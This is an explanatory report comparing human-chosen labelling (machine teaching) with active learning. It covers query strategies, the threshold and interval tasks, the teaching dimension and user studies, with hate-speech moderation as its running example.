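# How people teach concepts to machines by choosing what to label, compared with active learning

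## Concepts, labels and who chooses the examples

In selective labelling, a person trains a machine-learning system by deciding which examples to label. The person looks through the available material, picks cases that seem instructive, labels each with the right answer and checks what the system has learned from them. In active learning, the better-known alternative, the system picks the cases and the person only labels them. The choice of examples matters in both methods because unlabelled text and images are plentiful, while people who know the right answers have limited time.

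### The parts of a training process

For example, a website may want to filter hate speech from its comments. Each comment is an *item*. A *label* is the answer a person gives for an item, here "hateful" (positive) or "acceptable" (negative), and an item together with its label is a *labelled example*. The *concept* is the rule behind the answers, which assigns a label to every comment anyone could write. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines a concept this way, as a true-or-false function over a domain of items. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) uses a looser definition that allows more than two labels, including "undecided", so that a person can put off a hard case.

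The concept usually exists only in somebody's head, in a form they could not write down. A moderator can tell that quoting a slur to condemn it is acceptable and that throwing the same slur at another user is not, but would struggle to state the whole rule. Simard and colleagues point out that if people could state such rules, they would program them and would not need machine learning.

The *learner* is the program that turns labelled examples into a model, which is a working guess at the concept that can label new comments. The *pool* is the stock of unlabelled comments, perhaps several million from the site's archive. The *training set* is the set of labelled examples given to the learner. The *test set* is a separate batch of labelled comments that the team keeps away from the learner and uses only to count the model's mistakes. It has to be separate because a learner could get every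 training example right by memorising it. This matters even more when a person has picked the training examples, because they may look nothing like the site's daily traffic, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how the filter will do in use.

### The version space

In much of the theory, the learner keeps a list of candidate rules and crosses off those that the labels contradict. Suppose the site already ranks comments for hostility from 1 to 5, and the learner considers only rules of the form "block everything ranked *k* or higher". That gives five rules, plus a sixth that blocks nothing. A moderator labels a comment ranked 4 as hateful, which eliminates the rule that blocks only rank 5 and the one that blocks nothing. The moderator then labels a comment ranked 2 as acceptable, which eliminates *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. The remaining rules, *k* = 3 and *k* = 4, make up the *version space*,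 the set of rules the learner still considers possible.

Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, write the definition as

$$VS(D) = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every example } (x_i, y_i) \text{ in } D\}$$

where *D* is the set of labelled examples so far, each *x* is an item, each *y* is its label, and *H*, the hypothesis space, contains every rule the learner can represent at all.

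Even with six rules, the choice of the next comment matters. Labelling a comment ranked 3 would leave only one of the two surviving rules, whichever label it gets, while labelling one ranked 5 would eliminate neither, because both rules block it. A wrong label does more harm than a useless one. If the moderator had mistakenly marked the comment ranked 4 as acceptable, that label would have eliminated every rule up to *k* = 4, including the right one, and later correct labels could not restore it. Practical learners are less strict. For tasks that no available rule fits perfectly, Suh and colleagues let the version space include rules with low error instead of requiring perfect agreement. The hypothesis space can also be the problem. If the ranking ignores context, no rule about hostility ranks can express the exception for quoted slurs, however well the moderator chooses examples.

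### Four decisions

The names of training methods tend to combine several decisions. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of systems that learn from people's corrections to images, Sporring (2026) argues that asking which participant makes each choice is more informative than classifying a whole system as "active learning" or "teaching". Four choices cover most cases.

*A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) identifies who selects the items as the key difference between active learning, where the learner drives the selection, and interactive machine learning, where the user does. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between teachers who must choose items from a pool and those who may construct new ones. For example, a moderator who has noticed a new coded insult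 could search the archive for it or write a comment that contains it.

In nearly every method a person supplies the label, though not always the person who picked the item. In the product teams that Simard and colleagues describe, a "problem owner" collects the data, writes guidelines and sends a large batch, say 50,000 examples, to outside labellers. Sometimes software infers the label from the user's behaviour. Dudley and Kristensson describe ReGroup, a tool for building contact groups on a social network. It treats a contact the user skips over as an implied negative example, though the user may not have meant to reject that contact.

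People may change the concept as they work, although most of the theory holds it fixed. Simard and colleagues describe a person training a classifier for web pages about gardening, who first labels the pages of botanical gardens as positive and later decides that they are negative. A hate speech team might likewise begin by marking every use of a slur as hateful and then, after labelling hundreds of comments, decide to exempt people who use the word about themselves. Outside labellers usually cannot make that decision. In the process Simard and colleagues describe, the problem owner reads the finished labels and starts again if the guidelines turn out to be wrong. Each full round typically takes weeks. In *ALTO*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Boyd-Graber and colleagues observe that active learning can reduce the number of documents to label for people who know which labels they want, but that settling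 on the set of labels remains hard.

The last decision is when to stop labelling. In the theory of Suh and colleagues, an active learner stops once it can guarantee the required accuracy. A person choosing the examples has no such signal and may stop too early, wrongly believing that the learner has learned the concept. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis on the image-classification tool Crayons, was motivated by this problem, because Crayons gave users no guidance on which pixels to label or when the task was complete. Dudley and Kristensson compare training a model with designing a machine part on a computer. The part is finished when it is fully specified, but a model has no equivalent point, and perfect accuracy may be neither possible nor desirable.

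| Method | Who picks the item | Who gives the label | Who may change the concept | Who decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | Chance, by a random draw | A person | Nobody during training | Whoever sets the labelling budget |
| Active learning | The learner | A person | Nobody, in the standard theory | The learner, at a target accuracy, or whoever sets the budget |
| Selective labelling | A person | Usually the same person | That person, at any time | That person |
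| Label correction | An earlier process; a reviewer only chooses which items to recheck | The reviewer, who replaces an earlier label or a model's output | Nobody, since the aim is to match a settled concept | The reviewer, or whoever pays for the review |

The rows describe pure types, but working systems often mix them. In the *mixed-initiative training* that Suh and colleagues analyse, the person may supply a limited number of chosen examples, after which the learner chooses which items the person labels next. In Crayons, a user who paints over a patch that the classifier got wrong both corrects an output and chooses a new training example. Strict label correction changes only the labels on existing items, so a reviewer could fix every wrong label in an archive of English comments without teaching the filter anything about insults in Polish.

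### Two small tasks

Hate speech is too complicated a concept for exact results, so researchers compare the methods on much simpler ones. Two of these appear repeatedly in the active learning literature, and Suh and colleagues use both.

In the *threshold task*, the items are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely. An item *x* is positive if *x* ≥ θ\*, a hidden threshold, and negative otherwise. The learner is given the form of this rule but not the value of θ\*. If its guess is θ̂, it mislabels exactly the items between θ̂ and θ\*, so its error is |θ̂ − θ\*|. For example, if θ\* is 0.62, a guess of 0.60 mislabels 2% of items. The learner succeeds when its error is no larger than a tolerance ε (epsilon) fixed in advance. The version space here is the gap between the largest item labeled negative and the smallest item labeled positive. The hate speech filter would be a case of this task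 if a single, perfectly reliable hostility score determined every label.

The *interval task* uses the same items but has two hidden numbers, *a*\* and *b*\*. An item is positive if it lies between them (ends included) and negative otherwise, like an acceptable price range for a car. The error is now the total length of the stretches where the guessed and true intervals disagree. If the true interval runs from 0.30 to 0.40 and the guess from 0.32 to 0.45, the error is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. A guess that labels almost everything negative would have an error of only about 0.10, so a low error doesn't show that the concept has been learned. The same problem occurs with rare classes in real data.

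In both tasks, every label is correct and the concept stays the same, so if one method needs fewer labels than another, the difference comes from the choice of items. The number of labelled examples needed to reach a stated accuracy is called the *label complexity*. Suh and colleagues use it to measure how efficient teaching is, but acknowledge that it leaves out the effort a person may spend thinking up a good item.

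### Two research programmes called "machine teaching"

The phrase "machine teaching" has two meanings. For Zhu and colleagues, it is a mathematical problem in which a teacher already knows the target concept and designs the training set that is smallest, or takes the least effort, for a given learner to acquire it. The teacher leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and works backwards from it to the data. The teacher need not be human or well-intentioned. Their overview covers both tutoring software that picks examples for human students and an attacker who sends a spam filter emails designed to shift its threshold.

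Simard and colleagues use "machine teaching" to mean a branch of engineering and interface design that aims to make people more productive at building models. Their typical teacher is an expert in a subject other than machine learning. They estimate that there are tens of millions of such potential teachers, compared with tens of thousands of machine-learning experts, and they want tools that let these people teach by choosing examples, labelling them and explaining how they differ. They judge success relative to the human effort required, and they expect teachers to make mistakes.

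The mathematical programme came out of learning theory at the start of the 1990s. Goldman and Kearns presented a first version of their paper at a 1991 workshop, building on a model by Goldman, Rivest and Schapire in which a helpful teacher selects the items. Shinohara and Miyano arrived at the same basic framework independently. Interactive tools followed a decade later. In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware and colleagues (2001) had users construct the classifier themselves instead of preparing data for an automatic procedure. Fails and Olsen (2003), in a paper also titled *Interactive machine learning*, presented Crayons, which let interface designers train an image classifier by painting on pictures. Knox reprints their worked example in the course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*. The user paints a few strokes of skin and background, sees that too much of the picture is classified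 as background, paints the missed skin, then corrects the background now classified as skin, and has a usable skin classifier after a few rounds. Microsoft Research had a Machine Teaching Group by March 2016, when one of its members, Amershi (2016), gave the lecture *Human-Centered Machine Learning*. The report by Simard and colleagues followed in July 2017, and *Interactive machine teaching*, by Ramos, Meek and colleagues, later gave the approach a more specific name.

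Some people worked on both sides (Zhu and Amershi wrote the 2016 paper on label complexity with Suh), but the assumptions about the teacher are very different. In the mathematical work, the teacher knows the concept exactly and, in the standard case, also knows how the learner works. In the Microsoft programme, the teacher may know nothing about the algorithm and may still be deciding what the concept is. A proof that a tiny set of examples would be enough therefore does not show whether a moderator would find that set.

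From here on, *optimal teaching* means the mathematical study of teaching, and *interactive machine teaching* means the design of tools and methods for people who are not machine-learning experts. Selective labelling is narrower than interactive machine teaching because it covers only the choice of which items to label, not other things a person might convey, such as features or sub-concepts. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) uses "active teaching" for a setting in which a user selects training samples and learns from the machine's responses which ones help. This is close to selective labelling, but the name is easily confused with active learning. "Interactive machine learning" is a broader term that covers most systems a user refines through quick cycles of input and review, including some in which the learner also proposes items.

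## Active learning, in which the learner chooses the questions

In active learning, the learner uses the moderator's previous answers to choose which comment to ask about next. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with far fewer labels than a random sample would need. The reduction depends heavily on the concept, and is very large on the threshold task but can disappear on the interval task.

### The training loop

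Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the most common version as a loop over a pool:

1. The learner trains a model on a small starting set, say 20 comments that a moderator has labelled.
2. The model predicts a label for every comment in the pool, and a formula, the *query strategy*, turns each prediction into a score for how useful that comment's label would be.
3. The learner sends the top-scoring comment to the moderator, who labels it.
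4. The learner adds the new example to the training set, retrains, and goes back to the second step.

Settles illustrates the gain with 400 artificial points in two clouds, one for each class. A classifier trained on 30 random points got only 70% of the others right, because most of those 30 lay far from the border between the clouds. Accuracy was 90% when the learner picked 30 points close to its own estimate of the border. The gain was smaller on real text, where the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. Accuracy there was 81% after 30 queries, compared with 73% after 30 random posts.

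Drawing questions from a pool also ensures that people can answer them. In an older version of active learning, the learner makes up the items it asks about. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, they found that many of the generated images were hybrid shapes with no recognisable character. In a third version, items arrive one at a time and the learner immediately decides whether to ask about each, which suits devices with little memory.

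### Query strategies

The simplest strategy, *uncertainty sampling*, queries the comment whose label the current model is least sure of. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x H(x), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to label *y* for comment *x*, and *x*\* is the comment to query. With two labels, entropy is one bit when the model gives each label 50%, about 0.47 bits when it gives them 90% and 10%, and zero when it is certain. The learner therefore asks about the comments closest to 50%. A variant, *least confidence*, queries the comment whose most likely label has the lowest probability:

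$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

The two formulas always agree when there are two labels, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the model assigns the labels "hateful", "acceptable" and "undecided" probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% for one comment, and 50%, 25% and 25% for another. Least confidence picks the first comment, because its most likely label has a probability of only 45%, compared with 50% for the second. Entropy picks the second comment, which has 1.5 bits of entropy to the first's 1.37.

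*Query by committee* uses several models that all learned from the same labels but differ where those labels leave room, and it queries the comment on which they disagree most. The committee is a small sample of the version space, so a comment that splits it will count against some of the remaining rules whichever label it gets. Settles reports that two or three models can be enough. One way to measure disagreement, *vote entropy*, counts the label each model prefers:

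$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; -\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\,\log_2 \frac{V(y)}{C}$$

where *C* is the number of models and *V*(*y*) is the number that vote for label *y*. Votes ignore how confident each model is. A second measure takes confidence into account by averaging how far each model's probabilities are from the committee's average, $\bar{P}$, using a standard distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

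$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} D_{KL}\big(P_c(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\bar{P}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from a different goal, which is to find the question whose answer will, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly means re-estimating the model for every possible answer to every possible question. They show that the same quantity follows from the predictions alone, and call the result Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD:

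$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

*D* is the set of labelled examples so far, θ is the parameters of a candidate model, and *p*(θ | *D*) is how plausible that candidate is given the labels. The first term is the entropy of the candidates' averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their separate predictions. The score is high when each candidate's prediction is confident but the predictions differ. Sporring also writes BALD as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows that it is the committee measure above with each model weighted by its plausibility.

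The second term matters for comments that are inherently ambiguous. Suppose a comment is either friendly teasing or abuse, depending on who wrote it, and the text doesn't indicate which. Every candidate model predicts 50/50, so the averaged prediction is also 50/50. Its entropy is one bit, the maximum, so uncertainty sampling ranks the comment first. But each candidate's own entropy is also one bit, so the BALD score is 1 − 1 = 0. Zero is the right score because neither answer would favour one candidate over another. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a strategy using only the first term kept querying such noisy regions.

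With two equally plausible models, the scores compare as follows.

| The two models' probabilities for "hateful" | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Vote entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | undefined, since neither model has a preference | 0 |
| 51% and 49% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
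| 90% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0 |

Any of these strategies can waste questions on unusual comments. The models may disagree about a garbled comment, but its label would reveal little about the rest of the archive. Settles describes one fix, which is to multiply each comment's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. If retraining is slow, a team may send moderators a hundred comments at a time, and the hundred with the highest scores may be near-copies of each other. Settles reports that taking the top scorers generally works worse than taking a random batch. A later method, BatchBALD, scores the batch as a whole, so a near-copy adds little to the score.

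### Binary search on the threshold task

On the threshold task, a passive learner gets the labels of random items. With *n* items, neighbours are typically about 1/*n* apart, and the gap that must contain the threshold θ\* is of the same order. Narrowing that gap to a tolerance ε of 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels. To be 95% sure of having an item within 0.001 on a given side of the threshold, the learner needs about 3,000. Nearly all of these labels are useless, because only the two items closest to θ\* determine the gap.

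An active learner can query the middle of the gap each time. If θ\* is 0.62, it asks about 0.5 (negative), 0.75 (positive), 0.625 (positive) and 0.5625 (negative), and after four answers it knows that θ\* lies between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each answer halves the gap, so after *n* answers the gap is 2⁻ⁿ, and

$$2^{-n} \le \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.001, log₂ 1,000 is 9.97, so 10 labels are enough. For an error of one in a million, the active learner needs 20 labels and the passive learner about a million. Suh and colleagues note that binary search is the best any active learner can do on this task. Binary search reduces only the number of labels needed. In the version Settles describes, the learner still collects about as many unlabelled items as a passive learner would, sorts them, and then searches for the point where the labels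 switch.

All the query strategies above lead to binary search here. If the learner treats every threshold in the gap as equally likely, the middle item is the one that half of them label positive and half negative. Each threshold predicts the label with certainty, so entropy and BALD are both one bit for that item.

This result depends on correct answers. If the moderator wrongly labels 0.5 as positive, the learner asks its other nine questions below 0.5 and never gets within 0.12 of the true threshold. Active learning also saves fewer labels when no available rule fits perfectly. If even the best rule mislabels a fraction ν of items, a lower bound on the number of labels needed, cited by Suh and colleagues, grows in proportion to (ν/ε)². When ν is 0.05 and ε is 0.001, (ν/ε)² is 2,500.

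Yinglun Zhu's dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) observes that most theoretical guarantees for active learning assume little label noise and simple models. It proposes letting the model abstain from uncertain predictions at a controlled penalty, and proves that the number of labels needed can then fall exponentially without assuming low noise. It also extends the result to neural networks. A hate speech filter that abstained in this way would leave some comments for a person to judge.

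### Blind search on the interval task

On the interval task, the learner must find a positive item before it can search for a boundary. Suh and colleagues describe an algorithm that queries 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the remaining eighths, and so on over finer grids. A negative answer eliminates only the intervals that contain the queried item, so any interval that fits between neighboring queried points is still possible.

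The grid is certain to hit the interval once its spacing is no larger than the interval's width *w*. The spacing halves with each pass, so it first drops to *w* or below at some value greater than *w*/2, and the search takes at most 2/*w* queries. For a width of 0.01, that is up to 200. (On this particular grid 127 are enough, because 1/128 is less than 0.01.) The learner then runs one binary search to the left of the positive item and one to the right. If it locates each end to within ε/2, the total error is at most ε, and the two searches take

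$$2\log_2 \frac{2}{\varepsilon} = 2\log_2 2{,}000 \approx 22$$

queries for ε = 0.001. Up to 200 of the 222 labels therefore go on finding a single positive item, a job at which active learning is no better than luck. Random draws would hit an interval of this width after 100 attempts on average.

The limit on blind queries rises as the interval narrows, reaching 1,000 at a width of 0.002. When the width is close to ε, active learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as passive learning does. Extra dimensions also raise the limit. If the positive items fill a small box in *d* dimensions, the limit becomes 2/*w*ᵈ, which is 2,000 for a three-dimensional box 0.1 wide on each side.

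Suh and colleagues consider this phase unavoidable for some kinds of concept, and an entropy calculation suggests why. A question with a 1% chance of a positive answer yields about 0.08 bits on average, while each question in a binary search yields a full bit. Uncertainty sampling may even do worse than a grid. A filter trained without examples of a new coded insult may classify every comment containing it as acceptable with high confidence, so the comments the moderator most needs to label get the lowest uncertainty scores. A committee has the same weakness if all its members make the same mistake. Rare classes cause similar failures in real data.

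A person can end the blind phase immediately by pointing to one positive item. Someone who knows the concept exactly needs only four examples to teach the interval and two to teach the threshold.

### What it is like to answer

Counting labels doesn't measure the effect on the person who has to answer the questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. Each item was one of 552 possible pairs of paper shapes, one above the other. One concept was "house", a pink triangle on top of a square, with the other features free to vary. The robot kept a version space and used it as a committee to choose its questions.

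Every participant taught the robot four concepts, each in a different mode. In the first, the person chose every example, which the paper calls passive learning and this report calls selective labelling. In the second, the robot asked a question after every label. In the third, it asked only after a label that gave it no new information, or once more than 80% of the possible pairs had become uninformative. In the fourth, it asked only when the person invited a question.

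When people chose all the examples, only six of the 24 narrowed the version space down to the correct rule. The three modes with questions gave significantly better results, with no significant difference among them. According to the paper, people found it hard to keep track of how much of the space they had covered, and the robot's questions filled the gaps. Practice and differences between the concepts may explain part of the advantage, because everyone started with selective labelling and each mode always came with the same concept.

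People also enjoyed the modes in which the robot asked questions more, and thought it more intelligent in them. Several described constant questioning as the easiest way to teach, and one found it "really easy because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded or sidelined. On a scale from 1 (the person has complete control) to 7 (the robot has complete control), constant questioning scored 4.46, significantly higher than any other mode. Of the other two modes with questions, two thirds of people preferred the one that let them decide when the robot could ask.

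People could also ignore a question. They answered a larger share of the questions when the robot asked constantly, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected the less insistent modes to get more cooperation. This was partly because, in the less insistent modes, more of the robot's questions were ones it could already answer. It asked these because it could request a swap of only one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes had to go through an intermediate pair to reach a useful one. Some people noticed these questions and tested the robot instead of answering.

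The questions did not save a significant amount of time either. People who chose all the examples overestimated how much the robot had learned, which can lead them to stop too early. People in the other modes underestimated it and kept teaching after the robot had finished learning.

In an ordinary query, the person also can't see why the learner is asking. Ghai and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested whether explanations would help. They compared an interface that only asked for a label with one that also showed the model's prediction and one that showed the prediction with an explanation. For models early and late in training, they measured the labels people gave, how well the model learned, and people's trust, satisfaction and mental workload.

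Explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality and led them to give richer feedback than a bare label. The explanations also added to people's workload and caused *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement drifts towards an answer they have already seen. People's responses depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and their *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

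Anchoring is particularly harmful in active learning because the learner picks the items on which its predictions are least reliable. If a moderator accepts the model's suggestion on a comment that the model rates as 51% likely to be hateful, the label mostly repeats the model's guess, and retraining on it makes the model more confident without good reason. Hiding the prediction until the person has answered would avoid this, but then the person couldn't use the explanation while deciding.

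Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that active learning treats people as labelling oracles while the system controls the learning process, and that it assumes people are content to work as efficient labelling machines. They add that developers usually judge such systems by measures like accuracy, which capture little of the person's contribution.

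Still, the limited role has practical advantages. To answer a query, the moderator only has to judge one item, without knowing how the learner works, what it has already learned or which examples would help it next. The moderator can fit a few answers in between other tasks, and several people can work on the same batch. In the theoretical analysis by Suh and colleagues, the number of labels an active learner needs does not depend on the person's teaching skill, provided the answers are correct. When the person chooses the examples, they can keep labelling indefinitely without supplying the ones the learner needs.

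Sometimes the answers come from an experiment instead of a person. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast, where the label was whether a mutant grew. Choosing experiments by active learning cost a third as much in materials as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as running random ones.

### Evidence from practice and from pretrained models

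By 2009, most published experiments had found that active learning reduced the number of labels needed, though Settles warned that publication bias might explain some of this. He also pointed out that the examples are chosen to suit one model, so they may be less useful if a team later switches to another kind. Needing fewer labels doesn't always mean less work. In four datasets with recorded annotation times, labeling time sometimes varied so much between items that strategies that ignored it could do no better than random selection.

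Today's learners often start from a *pretrained* model, one that has already learned general patterns from a large collection of text or images. This changes what a query strategy can use. *XAL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses pretrained language models both to classify texts and to help select them. (It is separate from the study by Ghai and colleagues, which uses the same abbreviation.) One model predicts the label, and a second generates and scores an explanation for the prediction. The learner combines the first model's uncertainty with the explanation score to choose which texts to query, so the explanation helps choose the question rather than helping a person answer it. The method consistently outperformed nine other approaches on six datasets.

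Recent results on images are less favourable. Sporring's October 2026 review covers *segmentation*, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. In one 2026 study by Torpey and colleagues, the model used finished images as context for later ones, so the order of the images affected its accuracy. Putting the most uncertain images first beat a random order only when the model began with the best starting image, which the researchers could identify only afterwards.

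XpertLoop, another 2026 system in the review, retrains a model on medical scans that experts have corrected. Selecting scans by entropy alone sometimes did worse than selecting them at random, and how well a strategy worked varied between datasets. On the organ tasks, a score that combined entropy with the size of the organ or tumour reached good accuracy in fewer rounds than random selection. Sporring cautions that fewer rounds do not necessarily mean less work overall, since the system had to run the model on every unlabelled scan to compute the scores. XpertLoop also used test-set accuracy to decide when to stop, so the test set no longer gave an independent measure of the gain.

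Considering how much work each label takes can make a larger difference. In CEREALS, a 2018 experiment on street scenes that Sporring also reviews, the learner weighed its uncertainty about each image region against the predicted number of clicks needed to outline the objects there. It reached 95% of the accuracy available from the full dataset with 17% of the clicks, while selection by entropy alone needed 34%. But a program supplied the answers from existing labels, so the experiment measured recorded clicks, not the time people would have spent.

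## How few examples a teacher who knows the concept needs

An active learner uses most of its questions to find the concept's boundary. A teacher who knows the boundary can place labelled examples on either side of it straight away. This takes two examples on the threshold task and four on the interval task, however small the tolerated error. These numbers apply when the teacher knows the concept and the learner, and the learner can represent the concept.

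### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

A *teaching set* is a set of labelled examples that leaves only rules close enough to the target in the version space. Suh and colleagues make "close enough" precise. A set *D* is an ε-teaching set for a target rule *h*\* if

$$R(h) - R(h^*) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in VS(D)$$

where *R*(*h*) is the share of items that rule *h* mislabels. The *teaching dimension*, TD(ε), is the number of examples in the smallest such set. The original definition by Goldman and Kearns allows no error, so the examples must single out the target exactly. Their figure also covers a whole class of concepts, and is the number of examples that is enough for any member of the class.

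On the threshold task, suppose θ\* is 0.62 and ε is 0.001. The teacher labels 0.619 as negative and 0.621 as positive. Every threshold that fits both labels lies between those two items, so it is within 0.001 of the true one. For an error of one in a million, the teacher moves the two items closer together but still needs only two. With ε = 0, no finite set is enough, because some gap always remains between the two items. Exact teaching is possible when items come in steps. If a car buyer accepts whole-dollar prices up to $19,000, labelling $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as too expensive identifies the buyer's limit exactly.

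The interval task needs a pair of examples at each end of the interval. For an interval from 0.30 to 0.40, the teacher labels 0.2995 negative, 0.3005 positive, 0.3995 positive and 0.4005 negative. The learner can then locate each end to within 0.0005, so its total error is at most 0.001. The teacher already knows where the positive items are, so nobody has to search for them blindly.

| Tolerated error ε | Threshold, active learner | Threshold, teacher | Interval 0.01 wide, active learner | Interval 0.01 wide, teacher |
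|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 2 | up to 222 | 4 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 2 | up to 242 | 4 |
| 0.000000001 | 30 | 2 | up to 262 | 4 |

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) explains this kind of advantage in bits. A learner gains at most one bit on average from asking a yes-or-no question. A teacher knows the answer, so they can pick an example whose label the learner would have thought unlikely. In the threshold example, the positive label at 0.621 rules out 38% of the possible thresholds and gives the learner 0.7 bits. The negative label at 0.619 then rules out all but 0.3% of the rest and gives 8.3 bits. The learner would have had no reason to ask about 0.619 at that point, because the chance of a negative label was only about 1 in 300.

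The same advantage appears with more complicated concepts. A support vector machine is a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Zhu and colleagues show that a teacher can teach it any flat boundary, in any number of dimensions, by choosing two examples so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, count the examples needed to teach a *conjunction*, a rule that requires several yes-or-no features at once. Suppose the learner records six features of each comment, and a comment is hateful if it contains a slur, addresses another user and is not a quotation. The other three features (a link, capital letters, posting at night) are irrelevant. Two hateful comments that differ on all three irrelevant features show that none of them matters. Three acceptable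 comments, each failing only one of the three requirements, show that every requirement is necessary. That makes five examples, and no conjunction of six features needs more than seven. By comparison, Cakmak and Thomaz calculate that it takes 96 random examples to be 95% sure that a learner's error is at most 10%, and that an active learner needs between 10 and 64 questions to identify any such rule exactly.

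Some concepts take many examples to teach, even for a perfect teacher. Suppose that no item on the interval task is positive, and that the learner considers this possible. The teacher can show only negative examples, and any interval that fits between two neighbouring examples remains possible. Ruling out every interval wider than 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels, so the teacher does no better than an active learner. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that some short rules that combine yes-or-no features using only "and" and "or" require exponentially large teaching sets.

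### Why the teaching dimension is never more than the cost of active learning

The proof takes two lines:

1. When an active learner stops with a guaranteed error of at most ε, every rule that fits the answers has an error of at most ε, so its questions and their answers form an ε-teaching set.
2. TD(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-teaching set, so it is no larger than the number of questions the learner asked.

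Suh and colleagues call this the fundamental law of interactive classifier training. It guarantees that a small enough set of examples exists, but a teacher still has to find that set.

An active learner can need far more labels than a teacher who knows the concept. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 comments and the learner knows that exactly one is positive. The teacher can point to it, so the teaching dimension is 1, but an active learner may have to ask about 999 comments. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) cites a limit of log |*H*| times the teaching dimension on the number of labels active learning needs, where |*H*| is the number of possible rules. That would be about 10 questions for this archive, so the limit cannot hold for the teaching dimension as defined here.

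Wang and colleagues also study a teacher who helps an active learner. Each time the learner asks about an item, the teacher answers and adds a labelled example of their own. A teacher who can choose any example can work through a smallest teaching set, whatever the learner asks, so the total number of labels is at most twice the teaching dimension. But if the teacher always adds the example that eliminates the most candidate rules at that moment, the learner sometimes needs more labels than it would have needed alone.

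### Teaching as two nested optimisation problems

Real learners rarely keep an explicit version space. Most choose the parameters that minimise a measure of error on the training set. For these learners, Zhu and colleagues write optimal teaching as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta} \; \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 + \eta\,|D|$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(x,y,\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

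The second line defines the learner's problem. Given a training set *D*, the learner looks for parameters θ that keep both the loss ℓ and the size of the parameters small. The loss measures how badly the model fits each example. The penalty on parameter size, weighted by λ, keeps a few examples from having too much influence on the model. The result is θ̂, the learned model.

The first line is the teacher's problem. The teacher knows the target θ\* and searches over training sets *D*. The first term measures how far the learned model θ̂ is from the target. The second term counts the examples, and η sets how much accuracy the teacher would give up to use one fewer. The teacher can influence θ̂ only through *D*.

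Zhu and colleagues also give a more general version, in which the first term can be any measure of the teacher's dissatisfaction and the second any measure of cost, such as the time a person needs to write each example. A teacher could also limit the cost and get as close to the target as possible, or limit the error and minimise the cost. The second option gives the teaching dimension if the learner keeps a version space and every example has the same cost.

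The teacher wants the fewest labelled examples that together eliminate every wrong rule. Finding them is often hard, because this is the set cover problem, and no known method solves every large case of it quickly. A simple approximation is to keep adding the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules. For a learner that asks no questions of its own, the resulting set is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible size.

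### Why the teacher must know the learner

On the threshold task, the two examples work for any learner that fits its training data. For other learners, the teacher has to choose examples more carefully. Suppose a learner fits a straight line through the origin, *y* = θ*x*, and the teacher wants to teach a slope of 2 with one example at *x* = 1. The correct label is 2, because the target line passes through (1, 2).

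If the learner uses least squares, it picks the slope that fits the example best, which is 2. If it uses *ridge regression*, it also penalises large slopes, and it learns

$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1 and the honest label, this gives 2/(1 + 1) = 1, which is half the right slope. To get a slope of 2 from this example, the teacher must label it 4. In general, the teacher must add λθ\*/*x* to the honest label to cancel out the learner's bias toward small slopes.

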